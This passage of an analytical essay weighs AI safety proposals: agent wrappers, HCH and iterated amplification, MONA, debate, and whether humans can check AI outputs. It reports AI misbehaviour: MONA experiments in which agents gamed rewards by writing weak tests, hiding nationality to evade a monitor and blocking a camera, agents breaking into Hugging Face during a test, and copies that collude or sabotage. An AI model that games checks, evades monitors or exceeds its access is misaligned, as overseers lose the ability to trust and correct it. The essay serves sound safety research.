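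Developers have moved away from pure prediction. Mowshowitz quotes an instruction from OpenAI's mathematics evaluation to resolve each problem even if it was open. The prompt didn't have to present the answer as coming from the future, as a prompt for a pure predictor might. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has made models good at following such instructions, but alignment has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify that a model has succeeded.

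### Turning answers into actions

As with planners and chatbots, a short program can turn a good question-answerer into an agent. It lists some possible actions, asks for the probability that each would achieve a goal *G*, carries out the best and starts again:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;P(G\mid \text{do}(a),D)$$

The notation do(*a*) means that somebody performs the action *a*, rather than just observes that it has happened. A Scientist AI would be especially suitable for such a loop because its probabilities would be accurate. Bengio acknowledges the problem and looks to laws and institutions to control who can use such a system and for what. The wrapper makes misuse easy, and a badly chosen *G* would be dangerous even if the user were careful. But a laboratory that keeps its own copy unwrapped still has only a question-answerer.

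Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), partly on commercial grounds, that most people who have a tool AI will turn it into an agent. If a person spends ten minutes approving each step of a hundred-step job, the job takes nearly seventeen hours. A system that needs one second per step and no approval finishes in under two minutes. Customers will pay for the faster system, and companies that insist on human approval will lose business to those that don't.

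The other part of Gwern's argument is about intelligence, and it is a bigger threat to proposals like Bengio's. Gwern argues that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and when to stop. Suppose a material fails at some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to find it to within one degree. A system that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests. One that has to learn from tests at random temperatures needs about two thousand. If this is typical, a system that isn't allowed to make these choices will fall behind one that is, even at pure prediction.

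The mathematics of 2026 supports Gwern on choices about what to think next. The successful models decide for themselves which approach to try, when to give up on it and when to check their work, and developers trained them to do this by rewarding success. If OpenAI's description is right, hundreds of results needed no choices about anything outside the calculation. A tool that directs its own thinking is an agent in Gwern's sense, but its answers can still be its only influence on the world. Such a tool could do less in other sciences, where the data needed to settle a question often do not exist until somebody runs the experiment.

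His commercial argument is also about what most companies will sell, but one group using a question-answerer carefully might be enough to end the acute risk period. The group would still have to finish before a competitor's agent caused a catastrophe, unless laws slowed the competitors down. OpenAI says it is working to release its mathematics model responsibly, though according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company has given no date. Customers with access will be able to run the model in a loop with whatever tools they like, within the limits OpenAI manages to enforce.

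## Human scientists as evidence

Human scientists have bodies, bank accounts and colleagues they can persuade, so they can do more than answer questions. They have made great discoveries for centuries, and hardly any have tried to take over the world. Some optimists conclude that research ability does not necessarily make a system dangerous.

### Motive and means

Scientists might refrain from trying to take over the world because they don't want to, or because they couldn't. If they don't want to, great research ability can exist without a desire for power, and developers might be able to train an AI like that. If they lack only the means, their record is almost no evidence of how an AI that had the means would behave.

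These explanations are hard to tell apart, even in a famous case. Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, which suggests that he had little interest in office. But the post was largely ceremonial, and he said he declined because he lacked the aptitude and experience for dealing with people. Most scientists are never offered such a post. A physicist who wanted to rule the world would have to defeat billions of people, including many who are about as clever as she is and some who command armies.

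She would also share most of her values with the people she ruled, including the wish for humanity to survive, and she would depend every day on staff who could refuse to obey her. A misaligned AI might not share those values or depend on people in that way.

### Ngo's case for a safe Einstein

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered an AI at Einstein's level. Ngo pointed out that evolution has optimised human brains very little for science, and much more for surviving in a harsh environment and gaining power within a group. He inferred that an AI trained on science should match Einstein at science well before it matched the best humans at seizing power. He also thought people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. He expected that an intelligence without that history could answer questions fairly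 safely, even if it was noticeably above human level.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence. If equally intelligent men and women differ in how much they seek power, something other than intelligence must explain the difference. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. He thought a female version of himself would also try to save the world or take it over. The one example he named was a person from his own small community, which is weak evidence about clever people in general.

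Later in the same series of conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the range of human intelligence. Yudkowsky calls its ends the "village idiot" and Einstein, and usually considers the distance between them very small. He came to regret the first label because it suggests a damaged mind with parts missing, so Ngo offered to talk instead about a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo's argument had three steps:

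1. AI will be better than a village idiot at scientific research before anyone builds an AGI.
2. The village idiot still has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack.
3. The village idiot and Einstein have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI ran out exactly in the small gap between them.

If all three are right, narrow AI should eventually pass Einstein too. Yudkowsky rejected the first step. He suspected that an AI without much general intelligence would reach its limit below the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

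Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test using GPT-3. Ngo proposed giving a 10th-percentile person an economics textbook for a month, then asking the person and GPT-3 questions such as what happens to inflation when a government prints more money. Yudkowsky thought this would measure the wrong thing. He considered rearranging sentences about economics even less relevant to scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. He allowed that a later GPT might debate an economics professor competently by repeating arguments it had read, yet still be unable to do science. His own test was whether a system could invent a handaxe if nobody had ever seen one.

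By late 2026 general language models had proved hundreds of open mathematical results, which no village idiot could do, and most of the proofs are probably sound or fixable. Mathematics is only one kind of research, and the easiest to check, but in mathematics Ngo's first step now looks right, unless these models already count as generally intelligent. Yudkowsky had allowed for that possibility, saying that if a system learned to produce credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, its developers had probably trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". His prediction is therefore hard to refute unless somebody specifies in advance how to recognise a shallow system.

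The width of the gap also matters because it affects how long developers would have an AI that is useful but less capable than Einstein. Yudkowsky had already widened his estimate a little, because AI took a couple of years to go from professional level at Go to beating the world's best players. He still thought it would be weird to spend a long time with AIs that held humanlike conversations and ran their own corporations but were not much good at science. ChatGPT could hold such conversations in 2022, nearly four years before OpenAI released its hundreds of proofs. ChatGPT couldn't run a corporation, so it doesn't quite fit his description, but progress was slower than his remark suggests.

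### How science depends on other abilities

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that it should be easier for an AI to reach Einstein's level in science than in seizing power. But he thought that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how much science they can get from an AI without also getting skill at seizing power. Evolution selected humans for toolmaking and scheming, and their ability to do science was a by-product. Ngo reasonably infers from this that there is plenty of room to improve a brain at science alone, while Yudkowsky, also reasonably, infers that an ability trained for one purpose readily serves another.

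Yudkowsky described Ngo as believing that evolution could turn a villager into the mathematician John von Neumann by adding some features specific to science, and could even make a chimpanzee a better scientist than von Neumann by adding more. Yudkowsky himself thought that whatever people needed to invent aqueducts already generalises very widely, and that small advantages compound at the top of the range of ability. Ngo preferred to say that specialised instincts help a great deal. People with the right instincts beat von Neumann at soccer, art and music. Soccer shows how far specialisation can go, but it is a poor model of a new science, because players can practise the same situations thousands of times.

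Earlier in the same conversation, Ngo had asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never built AGI at all, since humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". Ngo found it a surprising coincidence that humans were so close to the minimum ability needed for science. He thought humans were instead the species that could barely manage civilisation, since people can improve spears and ploughs by tinkering but would never arrive at relativity that way.

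If Yudkowsky is right about this, it weakens the argument from scientists. Conquest is thousands of years older than science, so it presumably takes less general intelligence, and a mind general enough for new science would be more than general enough for conquest. Ngo can answer that humans found conquest easier only because evolution had prepared them for it. Testing this would require a great AI scientist that had learned nothing about people. The leading models can't provide that test because their training text includes a great deal about war, politics and persuasion.

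They also disagreed about how discoveries happen. Ngo described one picture in which a scientist works deliberately towards a goal, choosing hypotheses and testing them, and another in which progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with where the insight will lead. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in the right places, either because they had planned to or because past success and failure had trained their intuition. Ngo thought this was probably truer of humans, who have not been optimised much for science. He compared the alternative to sport, where a coach says what to practise and the player does almost all the work. If research could work like that, a person might be the coach and an AI the player.

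Human scientists are useful evidence for optimists even if Yudkowsky's picture is right. Scientists spend decades planning, choosing experiments and getting around obstacles, mostly within their own subject. Deliberate search can therefore stay within a field, at least when the searcher has human instincts and human colleagues.

### Von Neumann

Yudkowsky thinks the human quirks that reassure optimists begin to fade at about Einstein's level, and his example is von Neumann. Von Neumann helped to create utility theory, which describes consistent choice under uncertainty. It says that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if to maximise

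$$U=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where *u* is the value of each possible outcome *x* and *p* is its probability. Yudkowsky's point was that von Neumann was no "hypernerd" who put all his intelligence into mathematics and never formed opinions about politics or wondered whether he had a utility function.

A reader of the conversation objected that von Neumann didn't live like someone who maximised anything. He was terrified of dying, but he overate and reportedly wrecked about one car a year, partly because he sang at the wheel and steered in time to the music. Another reader replied that changing a habit takes effort, which he may have spent better on his work. That defence depends on how large the risk was. Suppose that one in a hundred such crashes would have killed him, and that he otherwise expected to live another twenty years. Each year of driving like that would then have shortened his life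 by an average of 0.01 × 20 years, or about ten weeks, which is a lot for a man so afraid of death to give up for singing at the wheel.

Yudkowsky's own comments slightly weaken the example. When Ngo suggested that knowing about utility functions makes people more consequentialist, Yudkowsky commented that it makes almost no difference to how effective they are, because people are so bad at examining their own thinking. Von Neumann's part in creating utility theory is therefore weak evidence that he followed it.

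His politics are more troubling for optimists. Around 1950 he reportedly wanted the United States to launch an immediate nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short American Heritage review of William Poundstone's book about him, repeats a remark that *Life* attributed to him: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the report is accurate, one of the century's greatest mathematicians thought hard about power and favored killing people on an enormous scale.

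Generals and members of Congress made the same argument as von Neumann, according to American Heritage, and so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Einstein, who worked at the same institute in Princeton as von Neumann, campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons. Two people that intelligent reached very different conclusions, so Yudkowsky's belief that smart enough people follow the same reasoning needs better support. Von Neumann also wanted his country to win, which is different from wanting to rule it himself.

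The attack never happened. Von Neumann could advise the government, and he joined the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1955, but he could not start a war without persuading people with their own views. His case suggests that human scientists are safe largely because they lack the means to do great harm, and that we should not count on their motives being harmless.

### Thirty thousand copies

Yudkowsky also considers human scientists irrelevant as evidence because he thinks ending the acute risk period takes skill well above theirs. But a group can exceed human skill even if none of its members does.

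He pointed out to Ngo that human brains don't scale or join together, whereas developers might run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was quite hard at the time to improve a neural network's performance by giving it more computing power while it ran. That was a fair objection in 2021, but developers have since trained models to reason for hours and to work in large groups.

As an illustration, suppose a company runs 30,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a competent human researcher and ten times as fast. In one year they do

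$$30{,}000\times 10=300{,}000$$

researcher-years of work. A field of 1,000 people would need three centuries to do as much. So it doesn't follow that a system is weak from the fact that each copy is only as clever as a person.

This supports the optimist's case for tasks that people could do if they only had enough labor. Yudkowsky considered a more extreme version, in which an AI does science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He couldn't absolutely rule this out, but said it would greatly surprise him.

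The same numbers weaken the comparison with human scientists. No group of scientists has ever been able to outwork the rest of humanity, but 30,000 fast copies might, at least at tasks done on computers. Having many copies reduces the skill each one needs to do something useful, but also the skill it needs to take part in a catastrophe, so it doesn't by itself change which becomes possible first.

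The structure of the work might. Let *W* be the total work in researcher-years, *L* the length in years of the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, *n* the number of copies and *s* their speed. The time needed is at least

$$t=\max\left(\frac{L}{s},\ \frac{W}{ns}\right)$$

Suppose a research problem takes 50,000 researcher-years and includes a chain of discoveries that would take people twenty years. The copies could supply the labor in two months, but the chain would still take them two years, and adding more copies would not shorten it. Steps that wait for laboratory results or human decisions would not run ten times faster. Breaking into thousands of computer networks and repairing their security flaws probably both involve much shorter chains. With enough copies, a workforce may therefore become dangerous before it becomes good at deep research, though the extra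 copies would also speed up defensive work.

Copies of one model may also lack the differences that let human colleagues restrain one another. If 100 people join a plot and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one model all make the same choice, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is the kind that reports plots, the chance that none of them reports it is 95 per cent. Real copies fall somewhere in between, since they see different things and don't always make the same choice, but METR found no agent that alerted a human during the attack of July 2026. Developers could make a group less uniform by mixing models from several companies, though models that learned from much the same text may still resemble each other more than human colleagues do.

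## Whether hard problems divide into safe parts

A company running thousands of copies of an AI could divide a job until each copy had only a small, short task that people understand, such as checking one calculation. No copy would then need to plan far ahead or get around obstacles, so none would need dangerous cognition, but together they might do something people can't.

This depends on whether hard problems divide in this way and, separately, on whether a combination of safe parts is itself safe. A problem might divide into harmless steps that add up to a dangerous plan, or the combination might be safe but unable to solve anything important.

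### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano described an ideal version in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would *if he had the machine*. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If Hugh and each copy ask two questions, the 100th level below Hugh contains 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) copies, each thinking about only one question. Christiano didn't know whether a buildable version would be as capable as the AI inside it.

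Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method, *iterated amplification*, that approximates the tree:

1. A person breaks a question into subquestions and gives them to copies of an AI model, which at first answers at random.
2. The person combines the copies' answers with her own judgement into an answer to the original question.
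3. The model learns to give that final answer without help.
4. The person now has slightly better assistants and can use them on slightly harder questions.

Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the model first imitates one person doing small tasks, then a person with a team of such assistants, and so on.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the model can find its position after 10 and then work out where 10 more would take it. The models learned all five problems almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program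 divided the questions, and Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real problems.

They expect that people often can, because the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can learn to match the team, and copies of the improved model can form the next team. If every round added 10 per cent, 25 rounds would multiply performance by about eleven (1.1²⁵). But the process stalls at the first kind of problem where a team does no better than one of its members.

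### Services and supervised reasoning

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) divides the work on a much larger scale, between whole AI services. His slides from the same year describe research and development as a collection of tasks that AI can automate, including the development of new AI services. An organisation that could quickly produce a service for any job would have general intelligence without a general agent. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he said that agents would be among its products but not central.

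Drexler's services are limited in role but need not be small. One that designs drugs might run a powerful search and learn from whether its drugs work. Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, therefore places his proposal partway along a spectrum that runs from training a whole system on its final results to building it from reasoning steps that people understand and supervising each step. An AI business adviser trained on results would learn to recommend whatever had turned out to be profitable, while one trained on process would recommend what looked wise to a well-informed person beforehand.

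Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two reasons for supervising the steps an AI system takes rather than training it on results. In long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, developers often have no results to train on. A powerful system trained on results may also learn to game the measure of success. Ought did not expect developers to stop training on results entirely, but thought that any reduction would help.

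### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for an action includes the rewards that the agent expects to collect later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

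Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. Under MONA, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by learning steps that look sensible to the overseer. Training gives it no incentive to set up a trick now that would earn reward later.

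Farquhar and his co-authors built three environments where such a trick earns more reward. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, and the third used a much simpler program.

| Environment | Trick learned in ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program | It wrote correct but very easy tests, then a poor program that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
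| The agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text | It hid the nationality in the tone of the text | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| The agent pushes one box into a hole while a camera watches | It blocked the camera with a box and then scored twice | One box in the hole |

Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent to decide loan applications in a setting where an applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, then used the tone of its description to decide. It hardly ever triggered the monitor. They conclude that training against a monitor can teach an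 agent to evade it.

The overseer must not base its approval on results. When the researchers scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the agent learned to hide the nationality again. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward.

MONA also does nothing about one-step tricks, such as flattering the overseer, because it only avoids rewarding tricks that take several steps. Each step must therefore be too small for the agent to do anything unacceptable within it, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. MONA does not remove aims that a model acquired elsewhere in its training, either.

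The method has a drawback that matters to the dispute with Yudkowsky. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and his co-authors think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Yudkowsky's first premise is that a sufficient task needs a plan people could not find. MONA can reach such a plan only if people can recognise each good step. Recognising a good step is easier than thinking of it, but not always possible.

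### Do hard problems divide?

A group can always match its best member by letting her do all the work. So to show that a problem can be divided, a group has to solve it without any one member doing a large part of the work.

In late 2018, Ought tested whether programmers could solve mathematical programming puzzles by working in turns. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen it. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. In total, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, enough time for one person to have finished many of them.

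The players' difficulties are more informative than their score. Some spent the whole ten minutes reading what others had tried. A chain of 41 players never fixed a mistake in one line of code because nobody had time to find it. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient when working in relay. The relay is weak evidence about HCH because the players worked in a chain. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that instead divides a question into a tree and shows each person a single branch.

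Wentworth has ridiculed HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. In 2022 he argued that most problems divide badly, and that this is already visible in real organisations, even when everyone in them means well. He agrees that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very effectively, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about any problem that involves the real world. But a plan to solve alignment this way must divide every subproblem, so it could fail if even one doesn't divide.

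A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. He often found that the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, or that a problem with a chip disappeared once somebody realised the users wanted something slightly different. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

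Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, had correctly predicted that the relay would go badly, but he considers human organisations a poor guide to AI. Copies of one model need not have interests of their own, as bureaucrats do. A company can work out an elaborate procedure once and train every copy to follow it. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers could also use strategies that no human organisation can.

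Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, though he thought that anyone relying on it should test it on people first. The point about size didn't persuade him because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that shared aims would help much, and another commenter gave an example. During the pandemic, the commenter's housemates trusted each other to be honest about their exposure to the virus but still spent hours every week negotiating rules. They solved this by charging each other a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, which gave them the information they had lacked about how much each activity was worth to the others.

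By 2026, AI models could read far more in a few seconds than a relay player could in ten minutes, so catching up takes them much less time. The engineer's difficulty is harder to remove, because a worker who sees only the laser can't suggest changing the algorithm, however quickly it reads. If the worker is shown everything so that it can make that suggestion, its task is no longer small.

### A million correct steps

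Even a problem that divides perfectly needs every step to be right, or somebody to catch the ones that are wrong. If each of *n* steps independently fails with probability *e*, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a job of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting helps a great deal. If three copies do each step and the majority wins, the step fails only when at least two of them make the same mistake. Assuming the worst, that any two mistakes agree, this happens with probability

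$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3\approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03 per cent, and the 1,000-step job now succeeds about 74 per cent of the time.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used voting among AI agents to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each agent chose a single move, and the system accepted a move once it led by enough votes. The system also discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as excessive length. It completed the puzzle without a mistake. In the simple model above, a majority vote among three agents would almost certainly fail at this task, but a majority vote among nine would succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

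This is strong evidence that unreliable parts can carry out a very long task reliably, but hardly any evidence that hard problems can be divided, because the Tower of Hanoi comes already divided. The researchers gave every agent the overall strategy and the current position of the disks, so no agent had to work out what the next subtask should be. The agents also needed to know nothing else, unlike the engineer with the laser.

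The calculation assumes that the copies' mistakes are independent. Suppose that a tenth of the 1 per cent error rate comes from misunderstandings that every copy shares. A majority of three then fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, and the 1,000-step job succeeds only 29 per cent of the time. Adding voters can't raise this above 37 per cent, because every copy gives the same wrong answer on the steps they all misunderstand. Voting does even less against deliberate errors. Copies with a shared goal of sabotaging the job could answer every ordinary step correctly and vote for the same bad answer on the one that mattered.

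### Where the planning goes

Even if a problem does divide, dividing it may require the dangerous cognition. The relay players were most productive when somebody else had worked out the next step, and working that out was often the hard part. Someone who is asked how to stop every careless laboratory has to choose subquestions whose answers would add up to a workable plan. If people choose all the subquestions, the system can do an enormous amount of work but is limited to divisions that people think of. Christiano and his co-authors suggest that a sophisticated model might eventually choose subquestions too. That model would have to predict which answers will help produce the desired result, much as a planner does.

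A system can also plan when none of its parts do. Suppose a crowd of people plays chess, with 30 legal moves in every position. One person lists the moves, others list the replies to each, and after four moves there are 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Somebody judges who is ahead in each position, and the people above them pass up the best option for whichever side is to move. The crowd as a whole searches for moves with good predicted outcomes, though nobody in it plans anything. The same arrangement could search for ways to disable a rival's data centres. Each person would answer a question that looks harmless, but the consequentialism would be in the result, as Soares says of plans.

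The divided system still has an advantage over a single powerful planner. Its builders choose what it searches for, and they can read the answers that pass between its parts. Nobody can read all 810,000 answers, but people could inspect a sample. If no part has an aim of its own, the system may be capable of great harm without being misaligned.

Wentworth thinks the whole system could go wrong even if every worker meant well. He imagines a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and argues instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker passes it on, whether or not it is true. A large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive one would reach the top. With 10³⁰ workers, that message might be extremely persuasive, although nobody had tried to make it so. This objection is stronger against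 the ideal tree than against one with a few thousand workers and a fixed form for answers.

Iterated amplification raises a further difficulty because it divides problems only during training. The finished model answers directly, and Christiano and his co-authors expect that it will generally not follow the steps that produced its training examples. They consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But people then understand how the examples were produced, not what the model now does. Developers could keep dividing problems after training and accept the lower efficiency, but competitors might not.

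The parts also have to stay separate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not stay separate. When every part is a copy of a general model, giving a copy a small task restricts what it can do only if the surrounding security holds.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to expose any dishonest part when most of the parts are honest. Two AIs defend different answers, and a human judge decides between them. When an argument is too long to judge as a whole, one debater divides it into smaller claims and the other picks the claim it considers false. They then divide that claim in the same way, until the question is simple enough for the judge. If a false conclusion always rests on some false claim, an honest debater should be able to lead the judge to that claim.

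Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that this often failed when they tested it with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater might know the conclusion was wrong but be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*. They had no fix for the problem and thought it might also limit iterated amplification.

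Barnes illustrated the problem with prime numbers. Computers can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors can be practically impossible. Suppose that a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. An honest opponent who picks a range at random may have only a 1 per cent chance of picking one that contains a factor. Otherwise, the debate moves to a true claim and the honest side loses. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the dishonest side can use a strategy that takes little computation to force the honest side to solve an intractable problem.

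*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides the argument as before. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each claim, and the prover can gain only by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't tell the false claim from the true ones either, so it has no good way to challenge any single estimate. But together the estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to defeat the argument.

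Under certain assumptions, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The most demanding assumption is *stability*, which means that the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An average of 100 surveys is stable because slightly lowering confidence in each one barely changes the result. A chain of 100 deductions is unstable because the estimator can give each link a 99 per cent probability even if all of them are sound, which makes the whole chain look as doubtful as the dishonest claim about prime numbers. The proof also assumes that training teaches both debaters to play well and that the judge gets the simplest questions right.

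One reader admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods based on division, and found the title a little misleading. That seems fair, because the proof shifts the difficulty to whether important questions have stable arguments. Some probably do, such as whether a drug works, where many separate trials can support the same answer. Whether an AI system is safe may be more like the chain, since overlooking one way it could fail can make the conclusion wrong.

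## Useful outputs that humans cannot check

Debate is a way for people to check an answer that they could not have found. Yudkowsky doubts that they can check the answers that matter most. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that if people cannot do a pivotal act today, an AI that can do it must know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything else the actions will cause, which makes the plan hard to check. He concludes that no AI output is both pivotal and safe to use once people have checked it, and he counts such an output as another form of the weak pivotal act.

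His example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the design could not have seen why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. He thinks designs that act on human minds would be the worst case, since people understand their own minds poorly.

The example supports only part of his argument. People in the thirteenth century could have checked that a working machine worked by feeling the cold air, without understanding how it was made. They could not have checked for harm that nobody thought to look for, but neither could twentieth-century engineers, who knew exactly why the air came out cold. Manufacturers used CFCs as refrigerants from about 1930, partly because these gases neither burned nor poisoned people, and two chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

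Yudkowsky adds that an AI whose every effect people could foresee would be much weaker than humans in the relevant domain. But nobody foresees every effect of a new bridge or vaccine. People who use an AI's design need only rule out catastrophe, which is easier, though still hard if the AI is trying to cause one.

### Three accidents

A reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation imagined asking an AI to design nanomachines and described two ways this could go wrong, the trap and the breakout discussed below. Wentworth replied that he thought a different kind of failure was more central.

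- *Trap:* the AI hands over what looks like the requested design, but the machine will do something else.
- *Breakout:* the AI does harm while it is still working on the design, for example by hacking its way out of the computer it runs on.
- *Unasked question:* the design is honest and works, but it causes harm that the user never asked about.

Inspecting a finished design can expose a trap hidden in it, but can't stop the system from breaking out while it is still working on the design. To prevent that, developers have to contain the system and watch it as it works. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while they were still working on their test.

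In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. It works, he shares the plans, and the world gets clean power. He never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have told him that they could. Before long anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home, and nobody can take the plans back. Wentworth compares the model to a table saw, which is safe only if its user is careful. But people want powerful AI for problems whose dangers, unlike a saw's, are not obvious.

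Some commenters objected that this is a story about misuse, or that a human inventor could make the same mistake. Both points are true, but neither makes such a design safer to rely on. Wentworth argued in the comments that if safety depends on the users, they take the risk again with every request, whereas a designer who builds in a safeguard takes it once. If each request has a one in a thousand chance of leading to an overlooked disaster, the chance that 10,000 requests lead to none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Another commenter replied that accidents have probably become rarer over the last few centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technologies, and hoped that people would likewise take this risk less and less often, so that the total risk stayed limited.

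A small team that wants only a few designs is in a better position than millions of users to ask whether each design could become a weapon, and then to ask the AI what else the team should have asked. One commenter suggested a system that keeps explaining until it believes the user understands the consequences. This should work fairly well if the AI is honest and knows what people care about. A pure text predictor might not help, even if nothing in it is dishonest. If 99 in 100 inventors would notice the danger and keep quiet, the published plans come from the one who didn't notice, and the predictor would imitate that inventor.

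### Checking and finding

Christiano disputes the link between an output being useful and humans being unable to check it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check something than to produce it. He later gave the example of a mediocre computer scientist who can recognise an important idea that she could never have had. He also noted that physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, relies on the same principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in software, but they can confirm a bug much more easily when a model gives them the line of code and an input that makes it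 fail.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from an unrepresentative class of problems. That class is NP, which is roughly the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values is not in NP, because he could not write down a test for the right choice. A desk and chair may seem fine in the shop but give their owner a sore neck much later.

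Wentworth had tested a related claim on portable air conditioners. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that two hoses cooled about twice as well as one, with large error bars, and he believes buyers would pay for the second hose if they recognised the problem. The result fits Christiano's view nearly as well as Wentworth's. Buyers may overlook the flaw, but once Wentworth knew that the hose mattered, he could measure the flaw with far less work than it takes to design an air conditioner.

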